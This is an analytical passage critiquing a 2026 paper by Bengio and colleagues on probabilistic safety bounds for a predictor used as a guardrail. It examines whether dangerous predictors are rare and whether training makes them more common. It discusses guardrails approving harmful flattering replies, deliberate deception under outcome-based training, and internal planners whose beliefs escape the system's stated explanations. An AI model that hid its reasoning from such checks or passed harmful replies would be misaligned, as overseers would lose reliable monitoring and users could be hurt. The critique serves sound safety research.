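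The 2026 paper also measures danger by the posterior's estimates, whereas the 2024 bound concerns the true probability of harm. If the data contain no sign of some hazard, the posterior's estimates leave it out, both in screening answers and in measuring the remaining risk. The system then passes as safe although people may get hurt. Better data could fix this, but more computation can't, because it only brings the predictor closer to the posterior.

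### How rare are dangerous predictors?

The argument that R is small resembles the argument that a monkey at a typewriter won't produce a novel. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot could cause severe harm only by approving 100 bad replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000).

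An appendix derives a similar result from geometry, for an idealised band in which errors are equally likely in every direction. Suppose a predictor answers a million queries and a harm depends on 100 of them. On average, those 100 queries account for one ten-thousandth of the total squared error. If a predictor is dangerous only when those 100 queries account for ten times that share, the formula limits dangerous predictors to fewer than 1 in 10^304.

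In this picture, greater accuracy makes harm less likely. As the total error shrinks, the same mistakes on those 100 queries make up a larger share of it, and errors that concentrated are rarer. But if the system is more influential, fewer mistakes may be enough to cause the harm, since one wrong answer to a government could matter more than thousands of wrong answers to individual users.

The results in both examples depend mostly on the independence assumption. A network answers every query with the same parameters, so one learned error can affect thousands of answers. If a predictor wrongly treats flattering a distressed person as harmless, it may approve all 10,000 bad replies for the same reason. The share of dangerous predictors could then be close to 1% instead of 10^(−20,000). Bengio and colleagues call their 1% illustrative and point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence.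 They also concede that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors are a kind that networks make easily.

### Does training make them more common?

Requirement 5.23, called "no large dangerous-set enrichment", is that C be finite, which is a weak condition by itself. With a finite number of loss bands, some finite C always exists because training can't raise a share above 100%, but a C derived this way gives a bound of at least 1. The safety claim depends on C being small compared with 1/R.

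The main argument for a small C is that training contains no signal about the consequences of predictions. Reinforcement learning from outcomes can search for the rare predictors that bring about a preferred future, but this training process rewards only agreement with the posterior. It could increase the share of dangerous predictors only if danger happened to be correlated with something that training responds to.

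This is a good reason to expect less deliberate deception than from a system trained on outcomes, but it doesn't show that C is small. Most random predictors with a given loss make scattered errors, while a trained network tends to make systematic ones, because it learns general rules and applies them everywhere. Training could therefore greatly increase the share of predictors with coordinated errors without favouring harm. If R is as small as the examples suggest, C would be enormous even if only a modest share of those coordinated errors were dangerous.

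Greater capability could raise or lower C. A better predictor may replace a crude rule with an accurate one, which would remove the systematic error the crude rule caused. But it may also develop an internal planner, which could produce coordinated errors more easily than a simpler network could. The paper argues that such a planner would either appear in the predictor's stated explanations or cause deviations that raise the loss, though it acknowledges that beliefs the network can't put into words might not show up in those explanations.

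Researchers can test parts of this. The paper proposes training many predictors, searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss, and checking whether anything the training algorithm responds to can predict which ones they are. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare. But even if testers could recognise every dangerous predictor and found none among 3,000 trained separately, the chance of training one could still be as high as about 0.1%, by the rule of three. The share of dangerous predictors before training is even harder to measure, because a random network almost never has a loss as low as a well-trained one.
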